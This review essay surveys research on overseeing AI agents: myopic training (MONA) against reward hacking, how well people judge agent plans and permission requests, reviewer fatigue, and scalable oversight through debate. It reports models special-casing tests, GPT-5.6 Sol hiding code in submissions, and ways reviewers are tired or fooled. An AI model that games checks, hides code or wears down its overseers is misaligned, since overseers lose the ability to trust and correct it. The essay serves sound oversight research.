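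A more skilled forecaster can reintroduce the problem too. If the overseer sets her approval by a prediction market, traders may foresee that a trick will earn a high score and bid up the price without mentioning the trick. Filan pointed out that an overseer could make the same kind of forecast herself. The problem arises only if she foresees the high score but not that the agent will get it dishonestly. Lindner agreed, though he thought this less likely than her foreseeing both or not foreseeing the score at all. It may become more likely as overseers get better forecasting tools, unless the tools also explain how each result comes about.

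MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that a single step is easier to check and can do less harm, which is true only if designers keep the steps small. Strategies like Move 37 would also be hard to learn with MONA.

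### Which signal the agent can influence

These papers seem to give opposite advice, mostly because their tasks differ. Liang and colleagues want the judge to see an action's consequences before rating it, while Farquhar and colleagues want the judge to ignore the consequences when deciding whether to approve it. The shop chatbot can change what a customer believes about a television but not the television itself, whereas the programming agent writes the tests that determine whether its code succeeds.

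Neither remedy would work well on the other's task. A chatbot trained with MONA on customers' immediate approval would still learn to exaggerate, since exaggerating takes only one step. A judge who waited to learn whether the code passed the agent's own tests would see trivial tests produce perfect scores, and might rate those tests highly.

A useful rule is to judge by a signal that the agent can improve only by doing better work. Hindsight about the television passes this test, as does approval of the questionnaire if the managers can see for themselves that it is bland. A signal that the agent cannot influence at all, such as a coin toss, would be immune to manipulation, but the agent could not learn anything from it.

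Even in this version, the judge has to find out what the agent can influence, which is hard to tell from the timing of her judgment alone. One of MONA's authors, replying to a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post about the paper, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks on a link, she would see which page opens before she rates the click. She would then be judging a single step ex post, which is compatible with MONA's main idea as long as a good result at one step does not earn the agent credit for earlier steps.

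Sometimes no available signal satisfies the rule. The hospital's agent can word its proposal to make the managers optimistic, and it can edit the waiting list they look at later. Neither their forecast nor the length of the list is safe to train on, and the managers can't use the rule to decide which is worse. They would have to create another signal, for instance by telephoning randomly chosen patients. More capable agents will probably be better at both persuasion and tampering, so judges will need to create such signals more often.

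The experiments are better evidence for this reasoning about incentives than for how often current agents would behave this way. The models they used, Llama-2-7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, date from 2023 and 2024. The language-model tasks in MONA had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In the shop, every product had a written list of features, so it was clear whether a customer had got what she needed, but there is no such list for judging a hospital merger.

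### Byrnes's objections and the replies

Steven Byrnes criticised the idea behind MONA in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* in 2023, before the MONA paper existed. He later added a note saying that people now also call the idea MONA, and a co-author of the paper confirmed that it was the same. Byrnes accepts that it prevents one problem, in which an agent does something slightly harmful that nobody notices, scores better because of it, and learns to do more of the same. This cannot happen if later results never earn the agent any reward.

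Byrnes doubts, however, that the method lets people see how an agent works. An agent could think privately for five hours and then propose one email. The overseer would judge the email, which is the outcome of a process she did not see, so he calls the name "process-based" "almost a shell game". The agent also learns to make proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations to become more elaborate and eventually to include falsehoods that the overseer cannot check, though he considers this less dangerous than learning to seize power.

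Byrnes also worries that the agent may come to want certain futures. To predict whether the overseer will approve, the agent has to predict what she thinks will happen, which is easier if it can forecast what will happen. Training would not remove those wants while they helped the agent win approval, but in an unfamiliar situation it might act on them against the overseer's wishes. Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar risk, that an agent might choose a step that commits it to a long plan of its own. MONA's training gives it no incentive to do this, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

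Byrnes objects most strongly to the loss of capability in agents that seek only approval, which he thinks might leave advanced ones unable to do anything significant. Lindner was more hopeful. He told Filan that he often recognises good research proposals he would never have thought of, so an agent trained on such approval might become a better researcher than he is. His argument relies on Christiano's claim that checking work is easier than producing it, and it does not answer Byrnes's point that the overseer must also pick the useful proposal out of many similar ones. But Byrnes says he has in mind future agents that learn somewhat like human brains, and that his argument may not apply to language models.

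Filan suggested an experiment that would help settle how much MONA reduces capability. Researchers could train a Go program using only a strong amateur's evaluation of each move as approval, and measure how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner called it a great proposal and said such programs were no longer very hard to train.

When the paper appeared, its authors did not recommend using MONA on existing systems. One of them explained, in a comment under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, that there was not yet much serious reward hacking, especially over several steps. That reason for waiting is weaker now, because GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to METR, an early step that was useful only for what it let the model do later.

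## How people perform when they review the plans and actions of AI agents

Few of the training experiments had a person read an agent's plan and decide whether it should go ahead. Other researchers have studied this kind of review, mostly for everyday errands and programming. The reviewers often approved plans or actions they should have refused. The agent's work may have been too hard to judge, but the reviewers may also have seen too little of it, grown tired, or trusted an agent that was usually reliable.

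### Plans for six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan before the assistant started, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

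Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The flawed plan for exchanging currency, for example, put two transactions in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so the assistant left out one of the transactions.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers scored their answers for *calibrated trust*:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a sound plan or distrusts a flawed one, and 0 otherwise

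Across the four groups, the average score was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the sound plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones. People scored so low on the flawed plans because they trusted nearly everything. The published averages imply that the 127 people who could not edit trusted about 87 per cent of the sound plans and about the same share of the flawed ones, so their approval was almost useless for telling which plans were good.

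The scoring somewhat understates how well people judged the plans, because a plan counted as sound only if it scored five out of five. The credit card plan scored lower, but the assistant still handled the payment correctly 78 per cent of the time when it worked alone, so trusting the plan was reasonable. People more clearly misjudged the currency plan. At least 80 per cent of those who could not edit it trusted it, though it never produced a correct result without editing.

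Editing did not help much overall, and average plan quality across all six tasks fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing raised the currency plan's average mark from 2.0 to about 2.4, and between 10 and 13 per cent of the exchanges then succeeded. But people also edited plans that had no faults. The alarm plan's mark fell from a perfect 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the assistant then set the alarms correctly less often.

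Correcting the assistant while it worked clearly helped on one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that broke the instructions. It succeeded 6 per cent of the time by itself and 23 per cent of the time when people could step in. Even with a top-rated plan, the assistant got 235 of 717 results wrong, about a third, so someone who approves a good plan still needs to know whether the agent can carry it out.

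The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the experiment shows little about how often a current agent's plans are flawed or how often it fails to carry out a good one. The experiment also used only one model, so it cannot show whether plans become harder to judge as capability grows. But it does show that people can miss faults in plans for tasks they understand well. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look trustworthy, and newer models write at least as clearly.

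### Judging the plan and the result of the same task

There seems to be no study designed to compare how well people judge plans with how well they judge results on the same tasks. The closest thing is a by-product of this experiment, because participants also said whether they trusted the execution to be correct. These are the figures for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the assistant:

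| Task | Plan | People right about the plan | Correct results | People right about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11% | 0% | 48% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 21% | 78% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% | 51% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 37% |

Participants correctly judged 51 per cent of the plans and 66 per cent of the results. Someone who trusted everything would have been right about 50 per cent of the plans and 54 per cent of the results. Participants did hardly better than that on plans, but they did notice some of the bad results. In the currency task, 11 per cent distrusted the plan and 48 per cent distrusted the result.

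This modestly supports the view that results are easier to judge than plans, but the conditions also favoured results. They arrived within minutes, and the assistant had no reason to fake them. Participants had already seen the plan, so they knew more when they judged the result. They also judged a record of actions in a simulation rather than a real holiday or bank balance. Even so, most of them accepted an itinerary that did not match the request, which they had been able to read.

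A proper comparison would randomly assign reviewers to see either the plan or the result, plant faults in half the cases, and repeat the test with weaker and stronger agents. Some companies could do much of this with their own products. Users of Devin, a programming agent, are asked to approve a plan and later the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers supervising agents by setting limits beforehand, drafting plans with the agent, watching it work and reviewing its output.

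In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people finished long tasks 13.5 per cent faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points than when they confirmed it only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred intermediate confirmation. This is a good reason not to leave all checking until the end, but it does not show whether people are better at judging plans or results.

### Approving one action at a time

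Many agents ask for permission before individual actions, whether or not they also show a plan. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected whole plans much more often, 39 per cent of the time.

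These rates are weak evidence about how well people judge. Most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user might also approve 97 per cent of them. Users may reject a plan because it is dangerous, but also because they want something added or have changed their minds. Neither post includes figures on how often users interrupted the agent or reversed what it had done, which would give some idea of how many approvals they regretted.

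The same company ran a more informative test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

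Tiredness can explain only some of the misses, since testers missed about 83 per cent of the commands even early on. The commands weren't hard to understand either. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and they may have assumed that somebody else had made it safe. Anthropic did not say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, testers who click quickly, and so get through more requests, may account for some of the decline. The company was also using these figures to argue for replacing most permission requests with its automated check.

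Developers describe their own reviewing in more flattering terms. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they paid more attention when an agent requested permission to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Paying more attention to such requests would be sensible, but Anthropic's testers mostly failed to notice a dangerous command when one appeared.

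### Habituation or deserved trust

People who approve an agent's work more readily over time may have stopped checking it, or they may have learned that the work is good. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They analysed 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent.

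The rise was 9.1 percentage points for changes written by GitHub Copilot (95 per cent confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3) and 3.8 points for those written by Devin (−0.8 to 8.3). The interval for Devin includes zero, so chance could explain that rise. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

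Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. The rise in approvals of agents' code was also more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date. If the agents had merely been getting better, the date should have mattered more.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give the agents. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out that the reviewers were right to trust it.

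Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what would follow if reviewers do tire. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, and then gets worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th review onwards. More approval requests made oversight worse. When the system sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent and allowed the rest.

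That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of tiring, which Turan did not measure in people. Two-thirds of the test actions were ones that somebody ought to have checked, a much larger share than in ordinary use. Anthropic's testers suggest that real reviewers start out far less reliable than Turan's, but the same thing can happen with their figures. Suppose the hospital's agent takes 500 actions a day, 10 of them harmful and spread evenly. If a filter sends a manager 40 requests that include 8 of the harmful ones, and she catches 17 per cent of those, she stops about 1.4 on average. If she has to approve all 500, and catches 17 per cent among the first 50 and 5 per cent after that, she stops

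1 × 0.17 + 9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6

This works only if the filter is fairly good. If it found only three of the ten harmful actions, she would be worse off than if she saw everything.

An agent, or an outsider who has gained control of it, could also tire a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the reviewer had to approve most routine actions, and an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40 per cent of the time.

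### What a permission request leaves out

Even an alert and suspicious reviewer may approve a harmful action if the request does not show the harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. They point out that approval requests show the command an agent wants to run but not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a developer may approve an ordinary build command without knowing that the program contains a malicious component, which then copies her login keys.

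The harm was beyond repair in 40 per cent of the cases where the reports gave enough detail to tell. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 per cent of the cases where the reports showed whether they had noticed. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report harm they never discover, so the second figure is weaker evidence for judging by results than it seems.

Zhong and colleagues treat the missing information as a design fault and built a file system to fix it. The system keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them, so the user can see exactly which files the agent changed or deleted before deciding whether to accept the changes. Judging results before they become final avoids some of the difficulty of forecasting them. The system would not help with a letter to a patient, because the hospital cannot see how the patient will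 respond until it has sent the letter.

The way agents work hides some of their activity from reviewers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents doubted that agents always do what they claim to be doing. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents were doing or which instructions they were following. A better interface could show reviewers more of this activity, but they would still have to read it.

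### Rules written in advance

People who approve too many of an agent's requests might do better if they decide beforehand what the agent may never do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the instructions.

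The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far. Those who decided on every action blocked 60 per cent, and those with help from a model blocked 54 per cent. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first two groups was statistically reliable. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask, so most decisions came back to the person who had written the rule. The rule writers approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group when the assistant asked.

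People who wrote rules approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided on everything. Tiredness is a poor explanation, because the rule-writers saw fewer requests, about 11 on average compared with 18. They did not have less information either, because every group read the same plain descriptions of the actions. The rule-writers may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, though the experiment did not test this.

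Not all of these approvals were mistakes. The assistant asked 31 rule-writers whether it could phone the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed, but such a call does little harm. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 let the assistant read private messages. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose a "never" rule for private information, although the task did not require any. The simulation involved no real accounts, so people might be stricter with their own. But they might also not notice that they need to be, because the rule-writers felt about as much in control as everybody else.

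### Which of these problems grow with capability

Some approval requests show a command without its effects, and some "ask" rules look cautious but only postpone the decision. Both are design faults that designers can correct without making the agent less capable. However, requests tend to need more information as agents take on longer jobs and hand parts of them to other agents.

Reviewers tire as they receive more requests, and a faster agent can produce more requests in a day. Designers can limit the number, but they then have to decide which actions nobody will review, and that decision is harder when the actions are unfamiliar.

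More capable agents also deserve more trust, which gives reviewers a good reason to stop reading their requests. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a request properly and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Even a perfect reviewer would read for nearly three hours for each harmful request she found. If a better agent made only one harmful request in 10,000, she would read for about 28 hours. Skipping the requests is reasonable if a harmful one would waste an afternoon's work, but not if it could blind a patient.

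None of these studies shows what happens when a plan is too hard for the reviewer to understand. The faults that people missed were a lost currency exchange, an obviously dangerous command and a request to read private messages. Reviewers would presumably miss more faults in a plan they could not follow.

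## Whether judging keeps pace with capability when AI helps the judge

People who review an agent's work don't have to do it alone. They can ask another AI system to look for mistakes, and that system may improve as the agent does. Whether judging gets harder then depends on which grows faster, the help or the work that needs checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI systems doing AI research, expresses this as a difference:

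oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

More capable AI can narrow the gap between what AI can do and what people can judge by helping people understand the work. It can also widen the gap by producing more work that people need to oversee. An organisation that can check the work may still decide that checking costs too much.

### Five changes in an agent's work

A more capable agent may take on harder tasks, work for longer, do more in a day, use less familiar methods and explain itself more persuasively. These changes need not happen together, and they affect the judging of plans and results differently.

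| What grows | Judging plans | Judging results |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Fewer people know enough to see a flaw. | Judging stays easy if anyone can recognise success, but not if only experts can. |
| Length | The plan leaves more to decide later, so approval covers less of what happens. | Results come later, and a bad one is harder to trace to its cause. |
| Volume | Reading time grows with the number of plans. | A random sample still shows the average result but can miss rare harm. |
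| Unfamiliar methods | The judge has less experience from which to predict the effects. | She can still see the benefits she expected, but may not look for new kinds of harm. |
| Persuasiveness | She may approve a good argument for a bad plan. | It matters little if she sees the result herself, and more if the agent reports it. |

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on difficult tasks by giving them the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They confidently rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

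So people could still judge the results of a hard task, but these judges had spent months on the same question, and most reviewers know less. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents' papers were also plainly bad, so the experiment does not show whether these judges would have caught a subtle flaw in an impressive paper.

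Tasks are getting longer as well as harder. METR's time horizons have grown from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's lowest estimate. These figures measure the ability to do a task, not to check it. But agents can depart from their plans during long tasks. In the research experiment, one agent set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours, so anyone who had approved its schedule would have approved a plan it mostly didn't follow.

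The clearest evidence on the volume of work to be judged comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. By April 2026, proposed code changes had grown 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them had grown 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a review with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. In open-source projects, too, most changes that people make with AI are closed without explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

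People who favour judging by results can point out that the company's results did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that were reversed did not rise, and developers were not unusually likely to write a fix soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was relying more on AI to judge changes beforehand, while its evidence about results was coarse.

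In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

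The advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Managers could therefore limit how much an agent writes in support of its plan, though a short proposal may leave out something they need. Political opinions have no agreed right answers, so these experiments don't show how often AI could win approval for a bad plan.

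Direct evidence on unfamiliar methods is scarcer. Cases such as Move 37 show that a strange action can be good, but they don't show how quickly judges fall behind as such actions become common.

### How AI can help a judge

The simplest kind of help is *critique*, in which a model lists possible faults and the judge decides whether they are real. In the research experiment, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, such as hand-picked examples. But they listed serious flaws among minor ones, so a judge who reads a long critique still has to work out which faults matter. The agents mostly responded to the critiques by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

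In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself. Debate works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Another method is to split a task so that each judge handles only what she knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) applies this to questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose an AI system has to choose between four possible diagnoses. A heart specialist may not know the right one, but she may be able to rule out heart disease. If experts rule out one wrong diagnosis per patient, and each wrong diagnosis is equally likely to be the one, a mistaken answer has a one in three chance of being ruled out. So

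share of answers that are wrong = 3 × share of answers that experts rule out

If they rule out the system's answer for 10 per cent of patients, the hospital can estimate that the system is wrong for about 30 per cent, without anyone having identified a correct diagnosis. The estimate measures how good the system is, but it doesn't show which of its other answers are wrong.

People and AI systems can also divide the judging between them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this by having both judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI system was right on 87.7 per cent of them, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the system 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdicts for only those sentences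 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or 91.3 per cent when people could also see evidence the system had found. This worked because the system's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it might be wrong, and because the sentences that were hard for the system were not as hard for people.

### A debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on non-experts. They wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or focused on exploratory research.

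Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, writing up to 100 words per round. They wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other's last point. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose a statement, said how confident she was, read a debate and chose again. In a comparison group, each judge questioned a single copy of the model, which defended one statement that could be the false one.

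Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate, a statistically significant improvement. It showed no real change among those who questioned a single adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because a debate that confused every judge into guessing would have raised the first group's accuracy from 41 per cent to about 50. The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 judges and the other group 80, too few to establish that 57.6 per cent is really better than 48.8. Another group read debates before discussing them, and its accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent. Guessing explains that result less well, but the improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

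Judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Judgments made after reading a debate with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, though only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. A principal who doesn't have to decide every case could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but accuracy fell from 72 to 48 per cent for Gemma-3-4b, a small model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance. A company that replaces its human judges with cheaper models therefore cannot assume that debate will help those models.

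### When the agent pulls further ahead

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps at one level of debater. To find out whether help keeps pace, researchers need to vary the abilities of judge and agent separately. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this by having many pairs of language models play four games, with one model as the judge and another as the agent trying to defeat it. They gave every model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating in a game is *J* and the agent's is *A*, then

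chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *J*)/400))

With equal ratings, the judge wins half the time. If the agent is 400 points ahead, she wins about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays low until a player is able enough to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally levels off when there is nothing left to learn. The slopes of the two lines determine whether judges keep up. If judge and agent both gain *D* points of general ability, the agent's lead in the game changes by

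(agent's slope − judge's slope) × *D*

Suppose a judge starts 200 points ahead of an agent in a game, which gives her a 76 per cent chance of winning. The agent's slope is 1 and hers is 0.5. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the agent gains 400 points in the game and she gains 200, so her lead disappears and her chance falls to 50 per cent. If she is instead a person whose ability does not change, she ends up 200 points behind, with a 24 per cent chance. In this example, AI help that improves along with the agent would slow her decline, but her chance would still fall unless her slope were at least as steep as the agent's.

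The real slopes differed from game to game. In the debate game, stronger judges chose the right answer more often, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In another game, where the agent hid a fault in a computer program and the judge had to find it, the agent's skill rose faster than the judge's. This was mainly because stronger agents more often wrote a fault that worked, and they were no better at hiding a working fault.

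These are the estimated chances of success when the agent is 400 points ahead of the first judge in general ability:

| Game | Judge succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame about an AI system trying to escape | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would score 50 per cent in Debate, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. All four figures come from fitted lines rather than direct tests at that gap.

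They also allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose both slopes are 1 and a judge has a 400-point advantage over an agent of the same general ability. Against an agent 400 points more able than she is, she has a 50 per cent chance of success. If she first checks a model 200 points above her, and that model then checks the agent, each step has a 76 per cent chance and the two together have about 58 per cent. Without the initial advantage, the chance would be 9 per cent with one step and only 6 per cent with two. Adding more checkers therefore helps when the task favours the judge, but can lower the chance of success when it doesn't.

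The models in these games were following instructions to deceive, and they are old by 2026 standards. The slopes suggest that judging can scale differently from task to task, but they are weaker evidence of how it scales today.

The gap in capability between judge and model may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examined models trained on the verdicts of AI judges at least as capable as themselves. The judge came to accept more answers in all 11 settings with records, but the models' accuracy on new questions did not rise by more than 4 percentage points on average in any of the 12 settings. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less badly, but the evidence did not settle whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the model mattered more. If the judge's own ability matters more, improving the judge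 would help the person relying on it even when the model improves just as much.

### Arguments, plans and results

Most of these experiments test judgments of arguments or finished text. Judges in the debate experiment chose between claims, and judges in the fault-finding game read a program without seeing what it did for its users. Even in the wargame, a language model acting as narrator decided whether the AI system had escaped.

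*ReplayRCA* (2026) deals more directly with results. It had AI supervisors intervene while other agents worked, then replayed the runs to measure what difference each intervention made. The two best supervisors improved the agents' scores by a net 29.1 and 27.5 points, too small a gap to tell which was better. The replays supply the missing comparison for simulated tasks, but the study uses results to grade the supervisors and doesn't test whether they could have judged those results themselves.

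None of these experiments has the same judge use the same AI help to assess a plan and later its results. How much the help improves judgment of each probably depends on why it is hard to judge. Help with reading and searching does little for a judge who lacks evidence. An AI system could search a long timetable for unfair waits, or compare every record the hospital's agent closed with later admissions. But it could not tell the managers what had happened to patients who never answered the telephone, or show them the result of a hip replacement before the patient had recovered.

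### When the helper is wrong

An AI helper may share the agent's mistakes, especially if both come from the same developer or learned from the same data. There is some evidence that using different models as helpers reduces this problem. When Carro and colleagues had seven different AI judges discuss a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. With seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. In the panels of copies, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did, so agreement among copies is poor evidence that they are right.

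A critic can also be persuasive and wrong. Jain and colleagues showed human raters different parts of the AI system's work on the sentences that were hardest for it. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when it was right but worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only its searches and quoted evidence improved from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when it was right, and did not get worse when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise treats helping human judges as hard when the AI system is usually correct.

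Showing the raters evidence without a verdict stopped helping after they had more practice, by which time their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Seeing the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the hardest sentences. A form of help that suits today's judges may therefore need replacing when either they or the AI system improves.

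Someone also has to check the AI that helps the judge. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI system rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could consult several AI reviewers, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient one. A principal can avoid the second problem by choosing the reviewers herself.

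For the first, she can plant known faults in some of the work and count how many the helper finds. But she still has to trust the helper when it reports no faults, and the faults people know how to plant may be easier to find than those a highly capable agent would introduce.

### How much effort each action receives

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* questions whether the main difficulty is that people can't understand an AI system's actions. It argues that if the system is not much smarter than they are, people could eventually understand almost any single action by spending a whole project's budget on it. But the system takes many actions, so each gets only a small share of the budget. A reviewer with ten minutes could miss a dangerous action that they could catch in ten weeks.

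On this view, an agent can become harder to oversee even if none of its plans is harder to understand. If three hospital reviewers work eight hours each and receive 480 plans a day, they have three minutes per plan. At 4,800 plans a day, they have 18 seconds. If an AI system clears 95 per cent of those plans, the reviewers have six minutes for each of the remaining 240, but no human looks at the other 4,560. The software company made a similar trade-off when it moved much of its reviewing to AI.

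More effort seems to help AI supervisors too. The two best supervisors in *ReplayRCA* wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (pieces of text) each time they checked an agent, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000 at its highest setting. These were different models, so the extra reasoning may not explain why the two did better, but a principal could easily test this by giving one supervisor more or less time.

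The essay accepts that some actions would be too subtle for reviewers to understand, whatever the budget. For those actions, the dispute over whether checking is easier than producing still matters. The essay also distinguishes having too few verdicts from getting them too late. Hiring more reviewers increases the number of verdicts, but a single difficult plan may still take several days to check. If the hospital's agent has to wait until Monday for a verdict on Saturday's operations, the theatres will stand empty or the operations will go ahead unapproved.

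## Which checks keep a principal in control of a deployed system

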